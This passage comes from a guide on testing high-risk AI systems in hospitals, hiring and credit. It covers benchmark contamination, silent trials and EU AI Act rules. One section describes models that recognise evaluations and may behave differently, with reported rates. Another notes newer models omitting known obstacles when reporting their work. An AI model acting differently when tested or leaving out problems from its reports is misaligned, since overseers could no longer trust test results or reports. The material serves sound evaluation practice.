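Stress tests measure only what the tester thought of. A team that has never heard of the new wristbands will not test for them, and a long list of passed tests may make the omission harder to notice. D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly related, so passing ten tests is weak evidence that a model will pass an eleventh. The search for the worst group partly addresses this problem, since it can find combinations that nobody named, but it can use only the characteristics in the records and the patients in the source data.

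The objection applies much more to passes than to failures. If the alert misses 40% of deteriorating patients who have no blood count, that is a reason to act even if the list of tests was incomplete. A pass supports a claim only about the conditions tested, and the provider should name those conditions.

A provider can also estimate how many conditions its list is missing by having two teams write lists separately. If one team names 20 conditions, the other names 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. That estimate is probably too low because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so pairing a team of engineers with a team of nurses would give a better estimate than using two teams of engineers.

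## Testing systems built on general-purpose AI models

Many newer hiring, credit and clinical systems contain a large language model made by another company. Such a model is trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage, and can then summarise a patient's record or compare a CV with a job advert without separate training for either task. The EU AI Act calls it a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds a hiring product on it is the provider of a high-risk system and must test that system, even though it did not train the model. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants may also become a provider, because Article 25 puts the provider's duties on anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose.

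### Training data that the provider cannot see

Suppose the makers of the hospital alert replace their own model with a purchased one that also reads nurses' notes. They no longer know which patients, hospitals or years the training data covered. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says little more about the training data than that the company used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Outsiders cannot tell from this how far hospital B's patients differ from the training data.

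The provider can still measure how its test data differ from the intended setting, and the test score depends on that difference. It can test the purchased model on labelled patients from hospital A and reweight the results for hospital C as before, because neither importance weighting nor the sample-size formulas use the training data. But the provider can no longer keep a hospital or period out of training, or be certain that the test cases are new to the model.

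### Test questions the model may have seen

A model that was trained on the test questions can repeat the answers, a problem known as contamination. If a model would answer 70% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, it scores 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. The risk is greatest for public benchmarks, standard sets of questions that many websites copy.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of 14 language models, tested for contamination by showing each model only the answer choices of a medical exam question and asking it to reconstruct the question. A close reconstruction is good evidence that the model has seen the original, but a failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model may recognise a question that it cannot reproduce.

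Newer questions are a better safeguard. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. A provider that uses public material can likewise test on cases published after the model's training cut-off, the date its training data end. It should leave a margin after that date, since later stages of training may use newer data.

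A hospital or employer can do even better by testing with private cases from its own records, which match the setting and have probably never been online. But testing through an internet service sends those cases to the model's maker. The contract should forbid the maker from keeping the cases or training on them. Otherwise, the next version may be trained on the test cases.

Credit systems can also look more accurate in testing than they are, because the model's training data may include news published after the loans were made. If a lender tests a model on loans from 2023, for example, the model may have learned from 2024 news that an applicant's employer collapsed. It can then appear to predict a default by using information that no lender had at the time. Testing only on loans made after the model's training cut-off avoids this, but the lender must wait to learn who repays. In the meantime,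 it can remove employers' names and look at early missed payments, though neither measure is complete.

### Exam scores and real clinical cases

Even without contamination, a high exam score may not carry over to clinical work. *From Small to Large* tested models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, first with answer choices and then without. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two largest drops were in models specialised for medicine. Random guessing explains part of the drop. If every question had four choices, a model that could answer 50.9% unaided and guessed at the rest would score 50.9 + 49.1/4, or about 63%. The remaining 19 points may come from ruling out wrong options, or from stricter marking of free answers. Most clinical uses don't supply answer choices, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

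Performance can fall much further when people use the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, gave members of the public written medical scenarios and a language model to help them. It also tested the models alone on 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions. GPT-4o did better alone than its users did with it in all 20 comparisons, Llama 3 in 19 and Command R+ in 17. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the benchmark questions while its users scored below 20%. These models date from 2024 and the scenarios did not involve real patients, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about a current hospital product. It is still worth testing both the model alone and people using it wherever staff have to question a system and interpret its reply.

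*MR-Bench*, the test in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), measures how well models reason about records from real hospital care. The best general models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored only about 60%. Some models with extra medical training had improved on exam questions but did worse on MR-Bench than the models they were built from. A company that chose its model by exam score could therefore have paid for training that made its product worse.

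*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports much better results on a narrower task. It tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. The best model scored 95.3%, and one small enough to run on modest hardware scored 91.1%. Finding a fact in a record is easier than weighing several facts over time, which probably explains most of the difference from MR-Bench. Each patient supplied about nine questions, so the questions are not independent tests, and a provider copying this design should calculate its confidence interval by patient rather than by question.

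Test cases can also be written locally. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) drew 507 cases at random from a pool of 5,107 written for primary care in Kenya. Five models and Kenyan clinicians answered the cases in free text. Panels of doctors then rated the answers, without knowing the source of each, on criteria including accuracy, safety and fit with local conditions. This method suits a clinic whose records are too sparse to test on, and it compares the system with the staff it would assist.

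*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that there are assumptions no benchmark can test, such as that a good answer leads to a good outcome for the patient. Testing that assumption requires a trial in the intended setting.

### Hiring tests with a known right answer

Hiring systems are harder to test because nobody knows who the best applicant was. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) observes that earlier studies compared a model's choices with human ratings or with the people an employer had already hired. Both benchmarks reflect past decisions, and there is no record of how rejected applicants would have performed, a problem known as selective labels. Commercial interests can also complicate testing. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares general language models with a matching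 product trained on real hiring data and made by the researchers' own company.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* instead constructs pairs of CVs for which the right answer is known. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) also uses constructed CVs. It separates required from preferred qualifications in public job adverts, then adds or removes evidence for them to produce 210 CVs. A CV with every required qualification should at least reach the shortlist, and removing a required skill, such as the database language SQL, should lower the applicant's chances. Four models rated each CV 20 times, giving 16,800 ratings.

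A provider can add pairs of constructed CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and should get the same result. Real CVs are messier, because applicants describe skills without naming them, leave gaps and exaggerate. Passing on constructed CVs shows only that a system can apply the stated requirements to tidy documents, so the provider also needs real, anonymised applications that several recruiters have judged independently.

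### Prompts, languages, documents and tools

A language model's answer depends on its prompt, the text it receives. Part of the prompt is the provider's instructions, which the provider can fix and treat as part of the system. The rest varies in use. In a hospital, for example, it includes the nurse's question, the patient's notes and the language of those notes. The test should vary these in roughly the proportions expected at the new site. If a third of the new hospital's notes are not in English, an English-only test does not measure how well the system handles them, and the report should give results for each language.

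The same prompt can also produce different answers. Many models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Can AI Judge You?* set the temperature to zero and still made 20 calls per CV, because small differences in how servers do arithmetic can change an answer. If the system shortlists an applicant in 14 of 20 runs, the outcome depends partly on chance, which an average over all applicants would not show.

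Repeated runs do not replace additional cases. With n cases and m runs of each, the variance of the measured average is

σ²_between / n + σ²_within / (nm)

where σ²_between is the variation between cases and σ²_within the variation between runs of the same case. Take 400 deteriorating patients and a sensitivity of 80%, with variances of 0.12 and 0.04. One run per patient gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, and 20 runs reduce it only to about 1.7. A few runs on every case, with more on those near the decision threshold, is a better use of the budget.

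Many systems also search a collection of documents, such as treatment guidelines, and add what they find to the prompt. Suppose the search finds the right guideline 90% of the time at hospital A, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time with it and 40% without it. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. At hospital B, where the documents are poorly organised and the search succeeds 70% of the time, accuracy falls to 78.5% with the same model. Testers should therefore record which document each answer needed, and include test cases where that document is missing or out of date.

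Connected tools need similar tests. OpenAI gave its models tasks that required a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its newer November models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. For the hospital alert, the equivalent test is to disconnect the laboratory system and check that the nurse sees a warning instead of a confident risk score.

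All this is a reason to test the finished product. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested several assistants on 50 real cases through their ordinary consumer interfaces. The researchers list this as a limitation because one product may have searched the web without being asked, so the results do not isolate the model's performance. For a provider, testing through an interface is an advantage, as long as staff will use the same one. However, the cases all came from January, so a hospital could not tell from them how the assistants would perform in summer.

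### Models that change after the test

Published scores often come from a configuration that a provider building on the model will not use. According to a disclaimer on the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by Fortune (2026), scores are "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. A provider that chooses a lower setting to save money or time needs its own results at that setting. Published scores can also be wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because the test had been misconfigured.

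A model may change while keeping the same name. OpenAI notes that the scores it now gives for earlier models may come from later versions and differ from those published at launch. The service may also pass some questions to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, queries on some sensitive topics went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw it on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, and that another firm, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly all biology questions. An average across all customers is therefore a poor guide for a clinical product. The provider should record which model answered each test case and count refusals as the plan prescribes.

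The remedy is to fix the exact model version in the contract and write a retest rule. Any change to the model, the instructions, the effort setting, the document search or a tool triggers a new run of the test before the change reaches users. Running old and new versions on the same patients makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the old version caught 320 of 400 deteriorating patients. The new one misses 20 of those and catches 12 that the old one missed, for a total of 312:

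| | Result |
|---|---|
| Change in sensitivity | 80% to 78%, a fall of 2 points |
| 95% interval for the change, same patients | −4.8 to +0.8 points |
| 95% interval for the change, if the two groups had been different patients | −7.6 to +3.6 points |
| 95% interval for the new sensitivity | about 74% to 82% |

The new version fails the test plan, which required the whole interval to lie above 75%. The provider should not install it on this evidence, even though the data do not show that it is worse.

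Some changes to the underlying model come without notice. To detect them, a provider can run the same 50 cases every night and investigate if any answer changes. If an update alters 5% of answers, this check has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of detecting it on the first night. The check works best on cases where the system normally gives the same answer each time, so the provider should choose those and keep them separate from the main test.

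### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. Developers call this detection "evaluation awareness" and look for it in the reasoning the model writes before answering or in its internal activity.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying 54,218 old coding tasks from its own staff and letting the model produce the next step. Signs of awareness appeared in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, but several models had produced that work, so the comparison is not exact. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its artificial scenarios, with 41.1% at a very high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's November card reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

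Anthropic's models show the same trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's latest card linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had already noted that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put this awareness into words.

For test validity, recognition acts like any other characteristic that is more common in the test than in use. Let r be the share of cases the model recognises as a test, s the share of real cases it mistakes for one, and e₁ and e₀ the error rates with and without recognition. The test then understates the error in use by

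(r − s) · (e₀ − e₁)

Suppose the alert fails to report missing laboratory results in 2% of the cases its model takes for tests and in 10% of other cases. If the model takes half the test cases and 1% of real cases for tests, the failure rate is 6% in testing and 9.9% in the hospital. The test itself has created this covariate shift. Reweighting could correct it if the tester knew which cases the model had taken for tests, but the tester can't know this when the model's output gives no sign of it. OpenAI writes that tests in which a model reasons about its grading can be treated like contaminated ones.

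It is uncertain how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI found 53% fewer cases of serious misbehaviour in Astra than in its predecessor, and a similar 57% fewer after removing the replayed tasks in which either model had shown awareness. But cheema complains that Anthropic's latest card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Most of these tests also concern rule-breaking and deception, whereas a model has less obvious reason to read a blood count differently in a test. The concern is greater for conduct that an examiner would notice, such as admitting missing data, asking for approval or treating applicants equally.

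Providers can make a test harder for the model to tell from ordinary work by replaying real records through the normal connection, with their usual errors and abbreviations. Invented patients are easier to recognise as tests, and so are constructed CVs. To check the replay, the provider can show a second model pairs of real and test cases and ask it to pick the real one in each. If it is right about half the time, it can't tell them apart. In OpenAI's replays, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the imitation was close but not perfect. A silent trial on live patients removes most of the remaining difference.

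### What the model's maker has to supply

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is intended for, the form and maximum size of its inputs, the technical requirements for integration, and the type and origin of the training data and how the maker selected it. The maker must also publish a summary of the training content. These duties began in August 2025, but makers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

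These rules do not entitle a provider to the training data or to a list of the benchmarks it contained, and makers may also protect trade secrets. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rules goes a little further, because makers that have signed its transparency chapter promise to answer requests for further information needed for integration, normally within 14 days.

Article 25(4) is more useful for testing. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The provider can use the agreement to ask for:

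- the training cut-off, including later stages of training
- a fixed version, with its retirement date and enough notice of changes to rerun the test
- a record of which model answered each request
- any results the maker has on the intended task and language, with the settings used
- a promise not to keep or train on test cases

A small provider has little power to negotiate with a large model maker. If the maker refuses to share information, the provider can complain to the Commission about a breach of Article 53 of the EU AI Act, but that won't produce a test result before launch. The provider remains responsible for the system, so it has to count missing information against the system. If it doesn't know the model's training cut-off date, it should treat every public test as contaminated and rely on private cases. If it can't get a fixed version of the model, it needs nightly checks and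 a way to switch the system off.

If the provider downloads a model's weights and runs it on its own computers, nobody else can change the model, which solves the version problem, and the test cases stay private. However, the model's maker may have to supply less documentation, because Article 53 exempts many free and open-source models from that duty. For the hospital alert, this trade-off is probably worthwhile, because a stable model can be tested thoroughly on local patients, and a description of the training data could not replace that test.

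## Trials in the intended setting before full use

Tests on past records cannot fully show whether a system will work on a hospital's live data, or what nurses will do when it raises an alert. A provider can find out in two steps. In a **silent trial**, the system runs on live cases in its intended setting, but staff cannot see its output. In a **limited live trial**, a small group of users sees the output and can act on it.

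### Running a silent trial

At hospital B, a silent trial of the alert system would have five steps:

1. The provider freezes the model and its alert threshold and connects the system to the hospital's live records. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes such a connection at Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch hospital, where the software runs every morning on all cardiology outpatients due that day.
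2. The system stores each prediction with its time, inputs and version, where nobody treating the patients can see it. If a nurse saw an alert and called a doctor, the outcome would no longer show what happens without the system.
3. The provider waits for the outcomes. The Amsterdam software predicts unplanned hospital admission or death within two years, so a full result takes at least that long. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the one of interest.
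4. The provider compares the results with its earlier estimate, which for hospital B was a sensitivity of 80% and 128 alerts per 1,000 patients. The number of alerts can reveal a fault early because it doesn't depend on outcomes. About 38 of the first 300 patients should have an alert, and fewer than 27 or more than 50 would be unlikely by chance.
5. The provider applies the rule in its test plan. If the system meets every pass mark, it can go on to a limited live trial. If the provider has to repair the system, it starts again with new patients.

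The sample size in the test plan is about 18,500 patients, so the trial would take just over a year in a hospital with 1,500 inpatients a month.

Reporting results by month can show whether performance is stable. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, covering 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. That is about 175 admissions a month. With that many, a monthly accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so only a large change would be noticeable.

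### What silent trials have found

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted which babies with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The two data sets differed in the babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent data sets.

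Live data also arrive late. Suppose a patient at hospital B deteriorates at 14:00, and the test plan counts only alerts raised by 12:00. A nurse takes blood at 11:00, but the laboratory reports the result at 12:45. If the stored record shows only when the nurse took the blood, a test on past data will count an alert as timely even though the live system could not have raised it by 12:00. Some inputs may not exist when the system needs them. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) notes that a model that relies on test results may lack them until a doctor suspects the disease and orders the tests. An input can also go missing if the hospital starts recording oxygen treatment under a code the system doesn't recognise.

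Silent trials are also useful outside medicine. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports one for a model that predicts who will become homeless, so that a county can offer help with rent. In September 2022 the researchers used the model to list the 100 people at highest risk. Over the next 12 months, 22 of them used homelessness services, close to the 20% the researchers had expected from past data. With only 100 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 31%, so the trial rules out a large drop in accuracy but not a moderate one. The existing process also gave rental assistance to 12 people on the list, which may have kept some of them housed and made the model's predictions look less accurate.

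A system can also perform better in a silent trial than in earlier tests. Campanella and colleagues (2025) tested EAGLE, which predicts from an ordinary microscope slide whether a lung tumour has a particular mutation. Its AUROC was 0.89 in the silent trial and 0.85 in the internal test on past cases.

*STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University, whose researchers led the review, reports in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that the review found huge variation in how people ran these trials and what they measured. When a silent trial is described as successful, a hospital should therefore ask what it tested. Even a good silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the system's output, because those who would act on it do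 not see it during the trial.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease is a well-known example of problems in live use. In Thai clinics, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software could give an answer within minutes and had matched specialists in tests on stored images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) studied its use in 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019.

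In the first six months, nurses ran 1,838 images through the software, and it rejected 21% of them as unreadable. Many clinics took the photographs in poor light, and only two had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because it could mean an unnecessary trip. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and one clinic screened 100 patients instead of 200 after losing its connection for two hours.

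A test scored only on readable images would miss most of this. If the software finds 90% of disease in readable images but rejects 21% of all images, it directly identifies only about 71% of cases, assuming disease is equally common in readable and rejected images. A silent trial could have measured the rejection rate, but not the nurses' reluctance to enrol patients.

Later results were much better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. In India, Brant and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of patients screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%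 and specificity 96.4%, although about 13% of sampled patients had no gradable photograph. The problem in the first Thai clinics was therefore fitting the software into clinical work, not a general inability to detect the disease.

### Designing a limited live trial

A limited live trial starts with a few users, close supervision and a rule for stopping. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends recording why clinicians override the system and suspending it if required inputs are missing or performance falls outside preset limits. The trial also needs a comparison group, because patients may do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the system.

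*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a trial of AI Consult, a language-model assistant that warns clinicians of possible mistakes. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, randomly assigned some clinicians to see the warnings. For the others, the software ran in the background and recorded the warnings it would have given. These records showed how often clinicians without the assistant left the same kinds of problem unresolved.

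The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. The study found no statistically significant difference in patients' reports of recovery, so the evidence for better decisions is stronger than the evidence for better health. It found no case in which the assistant's advice directly caused harm. An introductory period also revealed that slow systems in the clinics delayed the warnings, a problem that earlier testing had missed.

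### Measuring over-reliance

Users over-rely on a system when they accept its output even though they would have made a better decision without it. Over-reliance can cancel out the benefit of an accurate system. At hospital B, nurses with a paper score catch 70% of deteriorating patients in time. Suppose the system catches 80%, and nurses working alone would catch 70% of the patients it misses.

| What nurses do once they have the system | Deteriorating patients caught |
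|---|---|
| Act on every correct alert and keep looking for other cases | 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 94% |
| Act on every correct alert but stop looking for other cases | 80% |
| Ignore a quarter of correct alerts and stop looking for other cases | 0.75 × 80% = 60% |

In the last row, patients are worse off than with the paper score, even though the system's sensitivity is still 80%. That row combines over-reliance with ignoring correct alerts. People are quite likely to ignore correct alerts when three out of four alerts are false.

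To measure over-reliance, a trial has to compare users who see the system's output with users who don't, on cases the system gets wrong. If nurses without the system catch 70% of the patients it misses, and nurses with it catch only 40%, the 30-point difference measures the over-reliance. The trial should make the same comparison for false alerts that lead to unnecessary treatment. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that frequent agreement with the system may reflect either appropriate trust or too much of it, so the agreement rate is not a good measure of over-reliance.

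The system misses eight patients per 1,000 at hospital B, so even a large live trial contains few such cases. Researchers can create more of them, without putting anyone at risk, by planting errors in a simulated task. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) did this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so experience did not fully protect them. The size of the effect may differ on a ward, because participants in a simulation know that no patient depends on them.

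### Article 60 of the AI Act

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets the rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on the market. It originally covered only Annex III systems, but in 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended it to products such as medical devices. It therefore now covers the hospital alert, although the existing rules on clinical investigations of devices still apply. The Parliament and Council also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests for cars and some other products. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026.

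RGPD's *Article 60* reproduces the conditions, which did not change:

- **Approval:** The provider submits a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision.
- **Time limit:** The test can last up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
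- **Consent:** The people on whom the provider tests the system must give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time and have their data deleted. Police tests are exempt if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people concerned.
- **Reversal:** It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
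- **Registration:** The provider registers the test in an EU database and receives a unique number. Tests in policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section, and tests of critical infrastructure are registered under separate rules.

The provider must also report serious incidents, and it is liable for any damage under the usual EU and national law.

Requiring consent protects patients but can create a new distribution shift. Suppose a third of hospital B's deteriorating patients are too ill to consent, and the system catches 70% of them and 85% of the others. Its true sensitivity is 80%, but a trial on consenting patients alone would measure 85%. The reversal rule also protects some people better than others. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom the software rejected, but nobody can undo the harm to a patient who got no alert after the nurses had stopped watching.

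The Act does not say whether a silent trial falls under Article 60. The legal definition of real-world testing, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, covers temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation. A hidden alert arguably does not serve its purpose, since nobody can act on it. But the definition also refers to gathering reliable data and checking compliance, which a silent trial is meant to do. The provider should ask the authority whether Article 60 applies before starting the trial, because obtaining consent from 18,500 patients within a year would be a major undertaking.

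### Regulatory sandboxes

A provider can also test its system in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme in which an authority supervises development and testing under an agreed plan.

| | Test under Article 60 | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Authority's role | Approves the plan and can inspect | Supervises and advises throughout |
| Live testing | Yes | Optional |
| Time limit for live testing | Six months, plus six | The authority can waive this limit |
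| Fines under the AI Act | Possible | None if the provider follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith |
| Liability for damage | Provider | Provider |

In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running, with 12 high-risk systems, according to the latest count, cited in Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Five other countries were setting theirs up, and 16 had not announced any plans. Member states had until August 2026 to open at least one, but the 2026 amendment gave them another year. Marcelin warns that providers may choose the least strict country. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 4 December 2026) reported that member states had agreed common principles for sandboxes in all fields, which could reduce this problem. For now, though, Article 60 is likely to be the more practical route for most providers.

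### Testing before use or monitoring afterwards

Some people argue that only monitoring after deployment can reveal a system's real performance. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) come close to this view in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. They write that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment, because populations change, users adapt to the output and people find new uses. They still want audits during development as well as during use.

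The best evidence for their position comes from changes that no earlier trial could have included. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the first Epic sepsis model's alerts at 24 US hospitals before and during the arrival of covid-19. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though there were 35% fewer inpatients, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Users can change too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found a growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the fall, but a short trial would probably not have detected such a loss of skill.

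These findings strongly support monitoring, but monitoring detects harm only after it has happened. Suppose the alert's sensitivity at a new hospital is 60% instead of the expected 80%. A check after 50 deteriorating patients would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. By then the alert would have missed about 20 patients instead of ten. If 100 hospitals had started using it at once, it would have missed about 1,000 more patients than expected. A silent trial can reveal the same fault while every patient still receives the usual care.

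Monitoring results are also harder to interpret once the system influences treatment. Hospital B expects 32 correct alerts and eight missed patients per 1,000. If nurses act on the alerts and prevent half of those 32 deteriorations, the records will show only 16 correct alerts. The system would then fail its pass marks because it had helped patients, with measured sensitivity falling from 80% to 67% (16/24) and the share of correct alerts from 25% to 12.5%.

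The hospital can avoid this mistake by using the silent trial as a baseline and keeping the output hidden on a few randomly chosen wards for a limited time. It can then compare how many patients deteriorate on wards with and without visible alerts. The provider can add hospitals a few at a time and wait for results from each group before adding the next.

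## Choosing risk measures from the test results

When a test reveals a loss of performance, the provider has to find out how much of the loss comes from each cause before choosing a measure to repair it. A measure that corrects one cause can leave another untouched or make it worse.

### Dividing the loss at hospital C

The alert system's error rate is 29% at hospital C, compared with 11% at hospital A. Doctors' reviews of C's records give the rate for each age group:

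| | Share at A | Share at C | Error at A | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 60% | 35% | 45% |

Importance weighting predicted 23%, the rate that C's patients would have with A's error rates, so the older patient mix accounts for 12 of the 18 points. The other six come from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, since older patients with the same readings now have a 45% error rate instead of 35%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the general formula:

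E_T[ℓ] − E_S[ℓ] = (E_T[m_S] − E_S[m_S]) + E_T[m_T − m_S]

Here m_S(x) and m_T(x) are the average losses at the source and the target among patients with inputs x. The first term is the loss from covariate shift, and the second is the loss from concept shift.

The order of the steps affects the result. If the relation changes first, A's error rate rises from 11% to 13%, and changing the patient mix then adds another 16 points. Changing the mix first is more useful to hospital C, because it weights the change in error by the patients C has.

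The division is also less precise than the total. With 1,000 labelled patients at A and 300 at C, the 95% interval for the six points runs from about 0 to 12. Labelling 1,000 patients at C narrows it only to between 1 and 11, because the estimate still depends on just 200 older patients at A.

Singh and colleagues also test whether performance has fallen by more than a set amount in any group above a minimum size, then look for the inputs that explain the loss. At hospital C, the whole six-point effect comes from older patients, so the provider can correct the system for them and leave it unchanged for everyone else.

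Lenders divide performance losses in a similar way. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first tests whether a changed mix of borrowers explains a credit model's decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to the model. That remainder can also include the effects of labelling mistakes and faulty data. In the mine study, for example, Platte and colleagues found it hard to separate misplaced markers from real changes in the magnetic field.

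### Patients with no counterpart in the source data

Suppose some of hospital C's patients use a breathing machine at home, and hospital A has never had such a patient. Their error rate at A cannot be determined, so m_S has no value and the formula cannot be used. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the general point that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where source and target cases do not overlap.

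Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, solve this by comparing the two relations only on a shared population, made up of the kinds of case that are common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of a kind of case in the source and the target, its share of the shared population is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A provider needs labelled cases from both hospitals, but far fewer from C than it would take to train a new model there. The calculation has four steps:

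1. Measure the average error at each hospital, 11% and 29%.
2. Train a classifier to tell A's patients from C's, using equal numbers of each.
3. Weight each of A's patients by the estimated probability that they came from C, and each of C's patients by the probability that they came from A. Both groups then resemble the shared population, which is 64% younger and 36% older.
4. Calculate the error in each reweighted group. It is 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 35 = 15.8% with A's error rates and 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 45 = 19.4% with C's.

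The differences between successive figures divide the loss into three parts:

| Step | Error rate | Points lost | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A to shared population, A's relation | 11% to 15.8% | 4.8 | More of the difficult patients that A also has |
| A's relation to C's, shared population | 15.8% to 19.4% | 3.6 | Changed relation |
| Shared population to hospital C, C's relation | 19.4% to 29% | 9.6 | Patients who are rare or absent at A |

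This method assigns 3.6 points to the changed relation instead of six, because older patients make up 36% of the shared population and 60% of hospital C. The other 2.4 points are in the last row. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two patient-mix parts is somewhat arbitrary. The two-part division is easier to explain when every kind of patient exists at both hospitals, but the three-part division is needed when some kinds exist at only one. Patients on breathing machines have no weight in the shared population, so their errors count only in the last part.

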